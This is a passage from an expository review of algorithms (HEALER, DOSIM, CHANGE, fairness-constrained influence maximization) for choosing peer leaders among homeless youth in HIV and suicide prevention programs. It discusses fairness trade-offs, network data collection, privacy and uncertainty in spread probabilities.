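*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) speeds up the search by first finding good leaders within each group and then choosing among them. On one test network with 50 leaders, a version of this method took 1.3 seconds and had a price of fairness of 2.4 percent, while a competing method took 71 minutes and had a price of fairness of 2.9 percent. On another network, the price of fairness was between 14 and 20 percent. A drop-in center with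 60 clients has little need for the extra speed, but the difference between the networks suggests that a center cannot assume its price of fairness will be low because it was low elsewhere.

### Simulations on networks of homeless youth

Tsang and colleagues tested their rules on four networks of young people experiencing homelessness in a major US city, with 60 to 70 people in each. They divided each network separately by birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation, into two to six groups each time. They compared the greedy method, maximin and the diversity constraint, with 15 leaders and p = 0.1.

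The greedy method was the least fair by both of their measures. When they grouped youth by sexual orientation, the lowest group's share was close to zero, because one minority group received a single leader in one run and none in the others. With p this low, a small group's share depends largely on whether one of its members is chosen as a leader.

The diversity constraint reduced groups' shortfalls from their guaranteed minimums by about 55 to 65 percent, and it did nearly as well as maximin for the worst-off group. Fairness reduced the total benefit by roughly 5 to 13 percent (a "price of fairness" ratio of 1.05 to 1.15), and the reduction was larger under maximin.

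Maximin did surprisingly badly at meeting the minimums. Tsang and colleagues suggest that it kept adding leaders in poorly connected groups, where each new leader informed few additional people. The diversity constraint achieved almost as much in those groups and could then place its remaining leaders where they would inform more people.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues used six larger networks of homeless youth, with 124 to 296 people each, and grouped them by race. They simulated a suicide-prevention program in which leaders share information such as how to recognize warning signs. These are their results with 20 leaders, averaged over the six networks:

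| Objective | Gap between best-served and worst-served groups (percentage points) | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | 17.2 | 0% |
| Welfare function, α = 0.9 | 14.0 | 1.0% |
| Welfare function, α = 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.0% |
| Welfare function, α = 0 | 5.9 | 2.9% |
| Welfare function, α = −5 | 3.6 | 4.6% |
| Diversity constraint | 5.8 | 13.9% |
| Maximin | 2.3 | 10.5% |

A gap of 17.2 points is large when only 28.4 percent of all youth heard the message, or about 55 people in an average network of about 193. The welfare function with α = −5 would close most of the gap, but two or three fewer people would hear the message. Under maximin, about six fewer than the original 55 would hear it, and the gap would narrow by only another 1.3 points. This again suggests that maximin uses places to inform people who are very hard to reach.

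The diversity constraint reduced total reach less than maximin did in Tsang and colleagues' paper, but more than maximin did in Rahmattalabi and colleagues' paper. The algorithm may explain part of the large loss in the second paper. Rahmattalabi and colleagues used the more complicated target-based search for maximin and the diversity constraint, but the greedy method for the welfare function and for total reach. If the search found somewhat worse groups of leaders, the resulting loss would appear in the table as an effect of fairness.

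Fairness can reduce total reach much more in other settings. In a simulated landslide-preparedness campaign in Sitka, Alaska, with 16 groups that differed by age, politics and length of residence, maximin reduced the total number of people reached by more than 40 percent. In artificial networks, Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that differences in how well connected the groups were increased this loss by up to 25 percent, while differences in size increased it by less than 4 percent. A center estimating the loss should therefore consider how many friends each group's members have, as well as the group's size.

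All of these results come from simulations on real friendship networks among homeless youth. No young person received or passed on a message, and the researchers judged each plan with the same kind of model they had used to choose it.

### Groups too small to count

The survey behind the six networks recorded seven racial categories. Before running their simulations, Rahmattalabi and colleagues merged every category with less than 10 percent of a network's members into one called "Other," to avoid misinterpretation of the results. This makes statistical sense because in a group of six, informing one more person raises the share informed by 17 percentage points, so a fairness rule might rearrange the whole plan to reach one person.

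However, merging groups can hide the unfairness that the rules are meant to detect. Suppose the smaller group of 20 in the example is really two groups of 10. Plan A informs one person in each, while plan B informs seven people in one and nobody in the other. With the groups merged, plan B looks much fairer because it informs 35 percent of the merged group, compared with 10 percent under plan A. With the groups separate, plan B's lowest share is zero, so maximin favors plan A. The welfare function at α = 0 also favors plan A, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

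The groups included in "Other" also differ between centers. Black youth were the largest group in one network, at 41.5 percent. In another network, with 144 members, both Black and Hispanic youth fell below the threshold, so "Other" combined them with Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander youth. It contained about 29 people, a fifth of the network. A rule that protected this category could still have left out every Black young person at that center.

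Staff could check small groups separately when they review a plan, even if the algorithm merges them. They could notice without a statistical test that a plan includes no Native American leaders and that none of its leaders has a Native American friend.

### Who sets the rule and the groups

Someone has to choose α for the welfare function, and few people have an opinion about whether it should be 0.5 or 0. Rahmattalabi and colleagues argue that users can choose it without understanding the formula, by comparing the plans that different values produce, deciding how large a gap they can accept, and using the highest α that stays within it. In the example, staff and young people would decide whether informing five more people in the smaller group is worth informing eight fewer in the larger one.

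This is reasonable, but it leaves open who the user is. A researcher, a center director and a young person from the smaller group might choose differently. Someone could also pick a plan they already preferred and then justify it with the matching α. Agreeing on the largest acceptable gap before anyone sees a plan would make this harder.

*Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need the parameter. The method is for networks in which a single link can join several people, such as everyone who eats at the same table. It adds leaders one at a time, each time choosing the candidate whose scores for influence and fairness are closest to an ideal. In tests on seven real networks, it informed about as many people as leading methods and left much smaller differences between groups. But the formula for the distance to the ideal still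 determines how much influence to give up for fairness, so the method's designers make that choice instead of the program's staff.

The choice of groups matters at least as much as α, and survey designers may make that choice before anyone runs an algorithm. *A Longitudinal Exploration of How Connections to Staff Facilitate Efficacy*, which uses data from the same Los Angeles program, describes a question about racial identity that told youth to "Pick the one that describes you best." A young person who was both Black and Latino could choose either one or "Mixed race," and a fairness rule based on the answers would put that person in a different group depending on which they chose.

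People also belong to several groups at once, so a plan could be fair by race and by gender but still miss most Black transgender youth. Tsang and colleagues let each person count in more than one group, which protects Black youth and female youth but not necessarily Black female youth. When they applied race and birth sex together, groups fell somewhat further short of their minimums than with either characteristic alone, but the price of fairness stayed at about 7 percent for the diversity constraint and 12 percent for maximin.

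To also protect young people with each combination of race, birth sex and sexual orientation, a program would have to treat every combination as a separate group. Five racial categories, two birth sexes and two categories of sexual orientation give 20 groups, with an average of about three people in each in a network of 65. The groups would outnumber the 15 leaders, and the guarantee for Tsang and colleagues' algorithm would no longer apply.

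Rounding also matters with groups this small. If 15 of 65 youth are leaders, the proportional share for a group of three is 0.7 of a leader. Tsang and colleagues round this up to one, so their diversity constraint guarantees the group some benefit. The version that Rahmattalabi and colleagues describe rounds it down to zero and guarantees the group nothing.

Becker and colleagues suggest choosing leaders by lottery. If two similar groups compete for one remaining place, any fixed choice leaves one of them out, but a coin toss gives each an equal chance. Their algorithms set the probabilities so that the worst-off group's expected share is as high as possible, and this guarantee holds even when there are more groups than leaders. In their experiments, the lottery made the groups' chances much fairer and reduced total spread only slightly or not at all. The set of leaders actually drawn was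 often at least as fair as the sets chosen by earlier methods.

A lottery is easiest to defend when a program repeats it, because a group that loses once may win the next time. This argument is weaker at a drop-in center. The Los Angeles researchers waited six months between rounds at the same center so that new youth could replace earlier clients, and many of those who lost the first lottery would have left before the second.

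### Equal training places, equal reach and equal health

A center might prefer a simpler policy of training the same percentage of each group. This is easy to explain, and being a leader also benefits the young person directly. Leaders received payment and weeks of support, and Rice and colleagues found that gains in HIV knowledge during the trial were largely among the leaders.

Giving each group the same number of peer leaders does not necessarily give them equal benefit. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026) show this in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* with an example of two groups of three people. In the first group, all three are friends with one another. In the second, two are friends and the third has no friends. Each trained leader gives one unit of benefit to themselves and one to each friend. With one leader in each group, the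 average benefit is 1 in the first group but at most 2/3 in the second. Training both the person with no friends and one of the other two raises the second group's average to 1, but that group then has two leaders while the first has one.

They also derive a formula for the gap. Suppose two groups have the same number of members, the program trains the same share π of each without considering their position in the network, and each trained friend adds γ to a person's benefit. Then:

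expected gap in average benefit = γ × π × the difference in the average number of friends within each group.

If members of one group have an average of three friends within their group and members of the other have one, then training 20 percent of each group with γ = 0.3 produces a gap of 0.3 × 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.12. Raising the training rate equally in both groups widens the gap, because the better-connected group gains more from each increase.

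Du and colleagues' algorithm lets a planner limit how far the groups' shares of training places may differ, then searches within that limit for the leaders who make results most equal. It can swap a leader for someone in the same group whose friends are in the group that is benefiting less. In a network of 12 people, one such swap closed the gap and kept 97 percent of the total benefit. The formula assumes that each additional trained friend helps as much as the last and that benefits spread only from leaders to their direct friends. The researchers found that the trade-off changes under the independent cascade model, which makes neither assumption.

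Groups that are reached equally may still have unequal health, because some face a higher risk of HIV than others. Plan B informs eight fewer people in the larger group and five more in the smaller one. If informing a person in the smaller group prevents more than 1.6 times as many infections as informing a person in the larger group, plan B is better for health even without a fairness rule. If the ratio is lower, the program has to decide whether a fairer distribution is worth some additional infections.

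Groups may also differ in what they already know. Cao and colleagues point out that a popular person may reach many people who already receive similar information, while someone else reaches fewer people in a community that has heard less. A group that earlier programs did not reach may therefore have more to gain from the next one.

### Fairness in the Los Angeles deployments

None of the Los Angeles deployments used a fairness rule. The trial had recruited its last network by October 2018, before Tsang and colleagues published their definitions of fairness.

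The trial's results also do not show whether different groups benefited equally. Rice and colleagues report the participants' race, gender and sexual orientation at the start, but they break down changes in condom use, HIV testing and knowledge only by the method of choosing leaders. They adjusted for differences in characteristics such as sexual orientation, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but does not estimate the program's effect on each group.

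A breakdown by group would have been imprecise for the smallest ones. The trial's "Other" category, which included Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander youth, had 48 members across nine networks, about five per network. There were 94 transgender and non-binary participants, about ten per network. Larger groups would have been easier to study, such as the 221 Black participants and the 306 who were lesbian, gay, bisexual, questioning or asexual. Mixed-race youth made up a quarter of the participants, but they were more likely than others to miss both follow-up surveys.

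## Finding out who knows whom

Every method described so far for choosing peer leaders needs a record of who knows whom, and drop-in centers do not keep one. Yadav notes that gathering this information among homeless youth usually costs thousands of dollars and takes many months. The Los Angeles researchers tried several cheaper ways to gather it, but each one missed some ties.

A hidden tie is a contact between two young people that is missing from the recorded network. A young person with many hidden ties looks less useful as a leader than they are, and may also look impossible to reach.

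### Facebook contacts and field observation

The 2016 pilots first used Facebook to find out who knew whom. In the HEALER pilot, described in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016), an app recorded which participants were Facebook friends with each other. During the two weeks of recruitment, the research team also noted which participants regularly spent time together. Everyone in the study needed a Facebook profile, and five people created one to join. A new profile would show few friends, even if the person had many at the center.

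Rice and colleagues acknowledge that neither Facebook nor field observation shows exactly who knows whom. Some Facebook friends no longer talk, young people don't connect on Facebook with everyone they know, and researchers cannot observe many relationships. Outdated friendships were a particular problem because the pilots treated every tie from either source as certain, and HEALER could allow for missing ties but not false ones.

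By 2018, Wilder and colleagues considered social media an unreliable source for homeless youth because many had limited access to it and their online contacts did not match their real relationships. The researchers used interviews instead for CHANGE and the Los Angeles trial.

### A 1 percent chance for every unrecorded tie

In the 2016 pilots, the researchers assigned a 0.01 probability of a tie to every pair of participants without a recorded one, so the algorithm never ruled out a friendship completely. Yadav chose this simple rule because nobody had tested the existing statistical methods for predicting missing ties on networks of homeless youth.

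The 62 young people in the HEALER pilot formed 1,891 possible pairs. About 8 percent of these pairs had a known tie, which left about 1,740 without one. The algorithm assigned each remaining pair a 1 percent chance of a hidden tie, which implies about 17 hidden ties in the whole network.

Peer leaders then helped to fill the gaps by telling the researchers, when they came for training, about friendships missing from the network. The researchers added these before choosing the next group. Leaders gave information about an average of 13 uncertain ties per training round (16 in the HEALER pilot, 8 in the DOSIM pilot and 15 in the degree-based pilot). Each pilot had three rounds, so information from the last round came too late to affect the choice of leaders.

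Figures from the HEALER pilot suggest that the algorithm's assumed rate of hidden ties, 1 percent of pairs, was too low. The 11 leaders belonged to 616 of the 1,891 pairs, so at that rate at most about six hidden ties would involve a leader. Over three rounds, the leaders gave information about roughly 48 such ties. If most of these were real friendships, hidden ties were several times as common as the algorithm assumed.

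Using the wrong probability for uncertain ties can reduce reach. In one of Yadav's simulations, HEALER reached 18 percent fewer people when it used a 10 percent chance that each uncertain tie existed than when it used the true figure of 20 percent. Using the same probability for every pair also ignores useful information, since two people with several friends in common are more likely to know each other than two people with none.

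### Asking young people to name their friends

*A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) describes the interviews in the Los Angeles trial. Researchers asked each participant, "Who are your friends at this agency?" and accepted up to ten names. Two research assistants, who had also helped with recruitment, then checked which of the named friends had joined the study. The network included only ties between participants.

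The limit of ten probably cut few lists short, since young people in the CHANGE pilots had about three ties on average. The wording of the question may have left out more ties. According to Rice and colleagues, the network that matters for the program consists of face-to-face interactions. Two people who eat lunch at the same table every day might pass on a message about HIV testing without calling each other friends.

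CHANGE is designed to work with interviews of only about 20 percent of the youth, but the researchers report interviewing every participant in the trial. They may have repeated the procedure from the earlier CHANGE pilot, where they collected the full network for analysis but gave the algorithm only a sample.

### How CHANGE samples a network

Interviewing everyone can mean a hundred or more interviews and several days of work for a trained team. CHANGE starts with a fixed number of interviews, such as 12, and uses them in pairs:

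1. Staff choose a young person at random and ask who their friends at the center are.
2. Staff choose one of those friends at random and ask that person the same question. If they can't find any of the friends, they start again with a new random person.
3. Staff repeat these steps until they have used all the interviews, then combine the answers into one network.

The resulting network contains more than 12 people because the people interviewed name others. Anyone who was neither interviewed nor named appears to have no ties.

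Step 2 uses the friendship paradox, the observation that people's friends have more friends on average than they do. The sociologist Scott Feld described it in 1991, and *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (Lee and Jo, 2026) reviews the research since then. The earlier eight-person example shows how it works. A and B are each friends with C, D and E, while F is friends with G and H.

| Person | Number of friends | Average number of friends that their friends have |
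|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 |
| F | 2 | 1 |
| G | 1 | 2 |
| H | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.25 |

On average, a person chosen at random has 2 friends, but a random friend of that person has 2.25, because people with many friends appear on many lists. A and B are each on three lists, while G and H are each on one.

The same reasoning works for any network in which everyone has at least one friend. If a tie joins a person with a friends to a person with b friends, the first chooses the second with probability 1/a, which contributes b/a to the total in the last column. In the other direction, the tie contributes a/b. The sum b/a + a/b is at least 2, and it exceeds 2 whenever a and b differ. Each tie also adds exactly 2 to the total number of friends that people have, one for each end. The average for friends is therefore never lower than the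 average for everyone, and the two are equal only if every tie joins people with the same number of friends.

Wilder and colleagues found in both of their CHANGE pilots that participants' friends had more ties on average than the participants themselves. In a network of 72 young people, participants had 3.11 ties on average and their friends had 4.56. In a network of 64, the averages were 2.98 and 4.04.

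The researchers give two reasons why interviewing friends helps. People with many ties reveal more of the network, and they may make good leaders. A rough calculation suggests the second reason matters more. In the network of 64, six random youth and six of their friends would report about 42 ties, compared with 36 for 12 random youth. But both members of each pair would report the tie between them, so at least six of the 42 would be repeats. CHANGE therefore finds about as many different ties as random interviews would, but is more likely to reach well-connected people.

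### Why the researchers dropped ARISEN

CHANGE replaced ARISEN, an algorithm with a stronger theoretical basis than its own. Wilder, Immorlica and colleagues (2018) showed in *Maximizing Influence in an Unknown Social Network* that no practical method can find good leaders from a few interviews in every possible network. They designed ARISEN to use the fact that real networks usually contain communities, groups of people with many ties to each other and few to anyone else. They proved that the leaders it chooses achieve a guaranteed share of the best possible reach in a standard mathematical model of networks with communities. ARISEN also performed well in simulations on real networks, including some networks of homeless youth.

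ARISEN interviews a random person, then a random friend of that person, then a random friend of that friend, and so on. It uses each chain to estimate the size of the community the chain runs through, then chooses leaders from the largest communities.

These chains are hard to complete at a drop-in center. ARISEN needs chains of five to ten people, but Wilder and colleagues could locate only 53 percent of the contacts that young people named. If staff have a 53 percent chance of finding each particular friend, independently of the others, they would complete five searches in a row only about 4 percent of the time. Staff could instead accept any friend they find. The researchers found at least one friend for at least 80 percent of the youth who named any, but even at 80 percent per step, five steps in a row would succeed only about a third of the time.

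CHANGE needs just one successful search per pair of interviews, and a failed search does little harm because staff can start again with someone else. Nobody has tested ARISEN in the field.

### What youth, staff and researchers each noticed

Before using CHANGE to choose leaders, Wilder and colleagues tested whether young people's reports of their ties were accurate enough. They collected data on ties among 72 youth at a drop-in center by asking the youth, interviewing staff, and having researchers observe who spent time together.

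| Source | Ties recorded | Ties that youth also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 51 | 51 |
| Staff | 46 | 6 |
| Researchers' observations | 23 | 2 |
| All sources combined | 112 | 51 |

Few ties appeared in more than one of the three sources. Youth reported only 13 percent of the ties that staff described and 9 percent of those that researchers observed. The totals imply that staff and researchers identified no ties in common. Youth reports alone would give each person an average of 1.4 ties, less than half the 3.1 in the combined network.

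Such a small overlap could mean that many more ties exist than any source recorded. If youth and staff had each noticed a random selection of the real ties, an overlap of 6 would imply about 51 × 46 / 6, or 391 ties in total, nearly 11 per person. The true number is probably lower, because staff may mistake two people who arrive together for friends and may notice different kinds of relationships from those young people report. Forgetting also leaves some ties unrecorded. Wilder and colleagues cite a review which found that people forget between 10 and 80 percent of their ties when asked to list them.

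The researchers then tested how much the missing ties mattered for choosing leaders. They assumed that all 51 ties reported by youth were real and chose leaders using only those. They then added some or all of the other 61 ties to the network and simulated the spread of information. Even with all 61 added, information spread at least 87 percent as widely from these leaders as from those the same algorithm chose using every tie.

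This is encouraging because it means an algorithm can choose good leaders without knowing most of the ties. It doesn't have to find the best group of leaders if many other groups would reach almost as many people. But the test includes only ties that someone noticed. The loss could be larger if the real network has several hundred ties, or if the missing ties mostly involve particular young people.

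### Choosing leaders from 12 interviews

In their other pilot, Wilder and colleagues used CHANGE to run the whole program with 64 young people. They interviewed 12 (18.75 percent) and trained ten leaders in three rounds. They also collected everyone's ties in a separate survey, but did not use that survey to choose leaders.

A month after the CHANGE study began, the researchers asked participants whether a peer in the study had given them information about HIV prevention. Of the non-leaders who answered, 80 percent said yes, compared with 70 percent for HEALER and 71 percent for DOSIM, which had both used the full network. Wilder and colleagues attribute CHANGE's apparent advantage to chance and conclude only that it did about as well as the other two.

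Even that conclusion is uncertain, because only 34 of the 64 participants provided follow-up data, and some of those 34 may have been leaders. So at most about 27 of the 54 non-leaders, or half, are known to have received the message. Young people who had left the center by the follow-up may also have had fewer chances to hear it.

Simulations on the networks from all three pilots suggest that sampling reduces reach. With 12 interviews, CHANGE achieved 70 percent of the full-information reach on its own pilot network, 72 percent on DOSIM's and 88 percent on HEALER's. A center would have to decide whether avoiding about 50 interviews is worth reaching up to 30 percent fewer people. For many centers it may be, since the alternative is to have no network data.

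A center could also skip mapping the network and train the friends of randomly chosen people. Lee and Jo describe a field experiment in Mumbai that used this approach to promote iron-fortified salt among women in 50 residential buildings. When researchers told random friends of random women about the salt, or told random women together with their friends, 21 to 22 percent of women bought it. The share was 13 percent when researchers told only random women, and 7 percent when they told nobody. In an experiment in 176 villages in Honduras, choosing people whom others named as friends was more efficient than choosing at random for 34 of 117 health outcomes.

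Having random students bring their friends does not always help. In simulations of a program to reduce drinking in US high schools, also described by Lee and Jo, it was no better than choosing students at random. But the method is easy enough to use that it would be a useful comparison for CHANGE. The Los Angeles trial did not include it, so the results cannot show how much CHANGE's calculations add to simply asking people to name a friend.

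### Who is missing from the network

The network would have been incomplete even if every participant had answered the trial's question perfectly, because the researchers left out friends who were not in the study. If a young person named five friends at the center and only one had joined the study, the network would include only that one tie. If none had joined, the person would look isolated, even though they might have more friends than most participants.

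Gaps in the friendship data affect some young people more than others. Someone who arrived last week has had little time to make friends, and staff may not yet know whom they spend time with. If a group of friends all decline to take part, the whole group is missing from the data. People who visit rarely are harder to recruit and to find for a second interview. In the Los Angeles trial, Rice and colleagues found that participants who missed both follow-up surveys had used drop-in centers less often and for shorter periods. The same people may well be missing from others' lists of friends, but none of the Los Angeles studies measured this.

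CHANGE's sampling method adds to the problem. A young person whom nobody names can enter the sample only as a random first choice, while a popular person can enter through any friend. This is deliberate, since the aim is to find well-connected people. But the resulting network contains the least information about the youth who are hardest to reach, so the algorithm has little basis for choosing leaders near them.

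When a young person has no recorded ties, an algorithm treats training them as the only way to inform them. In the field, however, messages sometimes reached isolated youth, meaning those with no path to any peer leader in the recorded network. A low predicted reach for newcomers may therefore reflect poor data as much as a real lack of contacts.

When many people are missing from the network data, simpler methods can work better. Lee and Jo describe simulations of vaccination in networks modeled on people at risk of HIV and hepatitis C. Vaccinating the best-connected people prevented the most infections when few people were missing. Once more than half were missing, vaccinating people named by others was more effective. A center where most clients have not joined the study may face a similar problem, although spreading advice is a different task from stopping a disease.

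### Consent and privacy

Much of the missing network data reflects choices about privacy. The Facebook app in the HEALER pilot collected no information about people outside the study and did not appear on participants' profiles. Even so, nine of the young people researchers approached, about 13 percent, declined to take part, mainly because they did not want to share Facebook data. A program that depends on Facebook data therefore loses people who are more careful about privacy, along with their ties.

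Interviews give young people more control, since they can leave out relationships they would rather not mention. However, naming a friend also reveals something about that friend. This mattered less in the trial, because the network included only people who had agreed to join. Asking staff raises another problem, because young people may not expect a case manager to tell researchers whom they spend time with.

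CHANGE collects less information overall, since it asks 12 people about their friends instead of 64. But when staff approach the second person in a pair for an interview, they have to take care not to reveal who named that person.

Another option is to add random errors to the network before anyone uses it, so that no recorded tie proves that two people know each other. This is one way to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any single piece of data. Suppose a network of 64 youth has 95 real ties among its 2,016 possible pairs. If a computer gives each pair a 0.05 probability of being switched, from tied to not tied or the reverse, about 90 real ties would remain, but about 96 false ones would appear.

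If the computer changed only 5 percent of the entries, more than half of the recorded ties would be false, because most pairs of young people do not know each other and there are far more places to add a false tie than to remove a real one. An algorithm could take the error rate into account, but it could not tell which ties were real. It is therefore especially hard to keep individual friendships private and still choose good leaders in small networks with few ties.

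### The Chicago study

In *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention*, Khanna, Goodreau and colleagues (2018) wanted to find peer leaders in Chicago who could tell young Black men who have sex with men about pre-exposure prophylaxis, a medicine that prevents HIV. Of the 618 men in the study, 490 had a Facebook profile, 322 agreed to share their data, and 298 were able to log in. Although Facebook was common in this group, the researchers obtained data from fewer than half of the participants.

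Unlike the Los Angeles app, the researchers' app kept participants' full lists of friends. The 298 men had 182,998 Facebook friends outside the study, who had not agreed to take part. This gave the researchers many more possible leaders to consider, but they could not see which of the roughly 17 billion pairs of these friends knew each other.

To make the problem manageable, Khanna and colleagues kept only the 587 outside friends who were connected to at least 30 participants. They then used a statistical model to fill in the missing ties, creating 100 possible versions of the complete network, each with about 41,000 added ties. In the Chicago model, people with more friends among the participants were more likely to be friends with each other, whereas in Los Angeles every unrecorded pair had the same chance of being connected.

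One study compared two ways of choosing about 300 leaders. Eigenvector centrality gives each person a score that is high if their friends have high scores. The keyplayer method looks for a group that, taken together, is as close as possible to everyone else in the network.

| Method | Leaders chosen using the completed networks | Of whom also chosen using observed ties only |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | 301 | 252 (84%) |
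| Keyplayer | 312 | 113 (36%) |

Eigenvector centrality chose mostly the same people whether or not the researchers filled in the missing ties, and much the same people in all 100 versions. Khanna and colleagues conclude that it may be the better method for their program, but they note that they cannot know which method finds the right leaders.

Consistency is a weak reason to prefer eigenvector centrality. It favors popular people whose friends are also popular, so it can choose many leaders from the same part of the network, much as degree-based selection does. The keyplayer method avoids this by considering the group as a whole, but this means a few new ties in one part of the network can change who is most useful in another. HEALER, DOSIM and CHANGE also choose leaders as a group, so their choices may be similarly sensitive to missing ties.

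This does not necessarily mean they would reach fewer people, because two groups of leaders can have few members in common and still reach almost the same number. The Chicago researchers measured how many of the same leaders each method chose, while Wilder and colleagues measured how far information spread in their simulation with 61 added ties. For a drop-in center, a fall in reach matters to everyone the program is trying to help, while a change in the list of leaders matters mainly to the young people who gain or lose a place on it.

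## Choosing peer leaders when the spread is unknown and many do not attend

Even with a complete friendship network, nobody knew the propagation probability p, and staff at the drop-in centers could not tell which invited youth would come to the training. An algorithm needs both facts, and HEALER, DOSIM and CHANGE handle their absence in different ways. A fourth algorithm, CAIMS, focuses on failed invitations.

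### HEALER and planning over several sessions

*Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016) introduced HEALER, which recommends leaders for one training session at a time while some friendships remain uncertain.

HEALER treats the program as a partially observable decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices made without seeing the whole situation. The planner assigns a probability to each possible situation, makes a choice, and uses the result to revise the probabilities before choosing again.

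Yadav explains that the situation here consists of who has already heard the message and which uncertain friendships are real. Each choice is a group of youth to train. After a session, the new leaders tell staff which of their uncertain friendships exist. Nobody checks who else has heard the message, so HEALER estimates that using the independent cascade model. It is designed to maximize the number of people informed after the last session.

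In the eight-person example from the first section, suppose A comes to the first session and mentions being friends with F, a tie missing from the record. Without that tie, F would be the best second leader and would add 2 people to the expected total. With it, F has a 0.5 chance of hearing from A, and G and H each have a 0.25 chance of hearing through F. On average, one of the three would hear without a second leader, so training F now adds only 1 person. Training G or H adds 1.125, because either can tell F if A fails to, so one of them is now the best second leader.

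Finding the best plan exactly is impractical even for small networks. The eight-person example has 20 pairs with no recorded tie. If any of those pairs might be friends, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible combinations of who has heard and who is friends with whom. For the 62 youth in the HEALER pilot, the number of combinations has more than 500 digits. Yadav found that a leading method for such problems ran out of memory on networks of 10 people.

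HEALER uses several approximations to make the problem manageable:

1. It divides the network into as many parts as there are places in the session, cutting as few ties as it can.
2. For each part, it creates many possible versions of the network by keeping or dropping each uncertain tie according to its probability.
3. In each version, it simulates training a candidate now and randomly chosen people in later sessions, and counts how many people hear the message.
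4. It averages the results and recommends the best candidate from each part.
5. After the session, it updates the ties that leaders confirmed or ruled out, and plans again.

Choosing one person from each part of the network keeps leaders from clustering. Ties between two leaders cannot carry the message to anyone new. They made up 8 percent of ties in the HEALER pilot, 4 percent in the DOSIM pilot and 21 percent in the degree-based pilot.

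The benefit of looking ahead in HEALER is less clear, since step 3 fills the later sessions at random. In Yadav's simulations with ten sessions of four leaders, HEALER reached more than twice as many non-leaders as a greedy method. But in *Uncharted but not Uninfluenced*, Wilder, Yadav and colleagues (2017) compared HEALER with a greedy method that plans only the next session, using what leaders have revealed so far. Depending on the settings, that method's spread ranged from about 4 percent below HEALER's to 25 percent above it. Using new information after each session may matter more than planning several sessions ahead.

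### Putting a number on p

HEALER needs a single value of p. Staff in its pilot estimated the true value at around 0.5. The researchers assumed a range of 0.4 to 0.8 and found in simulation that HEALER's spread varied by only about 11.6 percent across that range. They used the midpoint, 0.6, for every tie.

This stability means that HEALER would inform a similar number of people at 0.4 and at 0.8. A different method might have informed many more at either value, so the stability does not show that HEALER chose the right leaders.

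The repeated attempts in the model may explain some of the stability. If an informed person tries three times to pass on the message, the chance of success is 0.78 when p = 0.4 and 0.99 when p = 0.8. Doubling p raises the chance by only about a quarter. Repeated attempts also make p hard to estimate, because its meaning depends on the length of a time step. A 0.6 chance of passing on the message each day describes a much faster spread than a 0.6 chance each month.

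In one of Yadav's simulations, HEALER reached 24 percent fewer non-leaders when it planned with p = 0.6 than when it planned with the true value of 0.7. Across a range of errors in p and in the probabilities of uncertain ties, reach fell by about 15 percent on average.

Social media companies can estimate p by watching hundreds of messages spread, but a drop-in center runs too few programs.

### Comparing each group with the best possible one

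DOSIM and CHANGE avoid relying on a single guess by looking for leaders who do well at every plausible value of p. Write f(S, p) for the expected number of people informed by a group of leaders S at a given p, and OPT(p) for the highest number that any group of the same size could inform at that p. If U is the range of plausible values, the problem is:

choose S to maximize the smallest value of f(S, p) / OPT(p) over all p in U.

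A ratio of 0.9 means that the group informs 90 percent as many people as the best group the program could have chosen if it had known p.

An algorithm that maximizes the smallest number of people informed across the range of p would plan only for the lowest value, because a higher p never reduces the number informed.

The eight-person example shows the difference. Suppose p could be either 0.1 or 0.9, with one attempt per tie.

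| Leaders | Informed if p = 0.1 | Informed if p = 0.9 | Smallest number | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.57 | 4.97 | 2.57 | 0.64 |
| A and F | 2.54 | 7.75 | 2.54 | 0.99 |

A and B are the best possible pair at p = 0.1, and A and F are the best at p = 0.9. A program that maximized the smallest number would train A and B. Compared with training A and F, this would inform 0.03 more people on average if p were 0.1, but nearly 3 fewer if p were 0.9. A program that used the ratio would train A and F, who are almost as good as the best pair at p = 0.1.

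The ratio gives unlikely values of p as much weight as likely ones. If staff have good reason to think p is near 0.5, they may not want a plan that lowers reach there to improve it at 0.05. The ratio can also make losses look smaller than they are, because f includes the leaders. If a program has 10 leaders and informs 17 other people when it could have informed 20, the ratio is 27/30, or 0.9, but the program has informed 15 percent fewer people besides the leaders than it could have.

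### DOSIM and choosing at random

Wilder and colleagues describe DOSIM's problem as a game between two players. One chooses the leaders, and the other, called nature, chooses the value of p that makes the ratio as small as possible.

They considered averaging over possible values of p instead. But if p is drawn independently for each tie from a range centered on 0.5, one attempt along a tie succeeds half the time on average, however wide the range is. For a single round of choices, this is the same as setting p to 0.5 everywhere. The average itself is unknown, and the program may have no basis for saying how likely each possible average is.

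DOSIM can use different probability ranges for friendships that staff label strong or weak. It begins with a game containing one group of leaders and one setting of the probabilities. It solves this small game, then looks for a group of leaders that does well under the current settings and a setting under which the current leaders do as badly as possible. It adds both to the game and repeats until neither search finds anything new. The greedy method finds the new groups of leaders, because an average of these ratios has diminishing returns, as f does.

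The solution may be a lottery over several groups of leaders. Suppose one group has a ratio of 1 when p is low and 0.6 when p is high, while another has the reverse. The ratio for either group alone can fall to 0.6, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an average ratio of 0.8 whether p is low or high.

As with lotteries for fairness, though, a center gets only one draw, which may pick the wrong group. Wilder and colleagues report that, in practice, DOSIM's lotteries include only a few groups, all with similar worst cases, so an unlucky draw does little harm. They also suggest changing the payoffs for a program that prefers a lower but more certain result.

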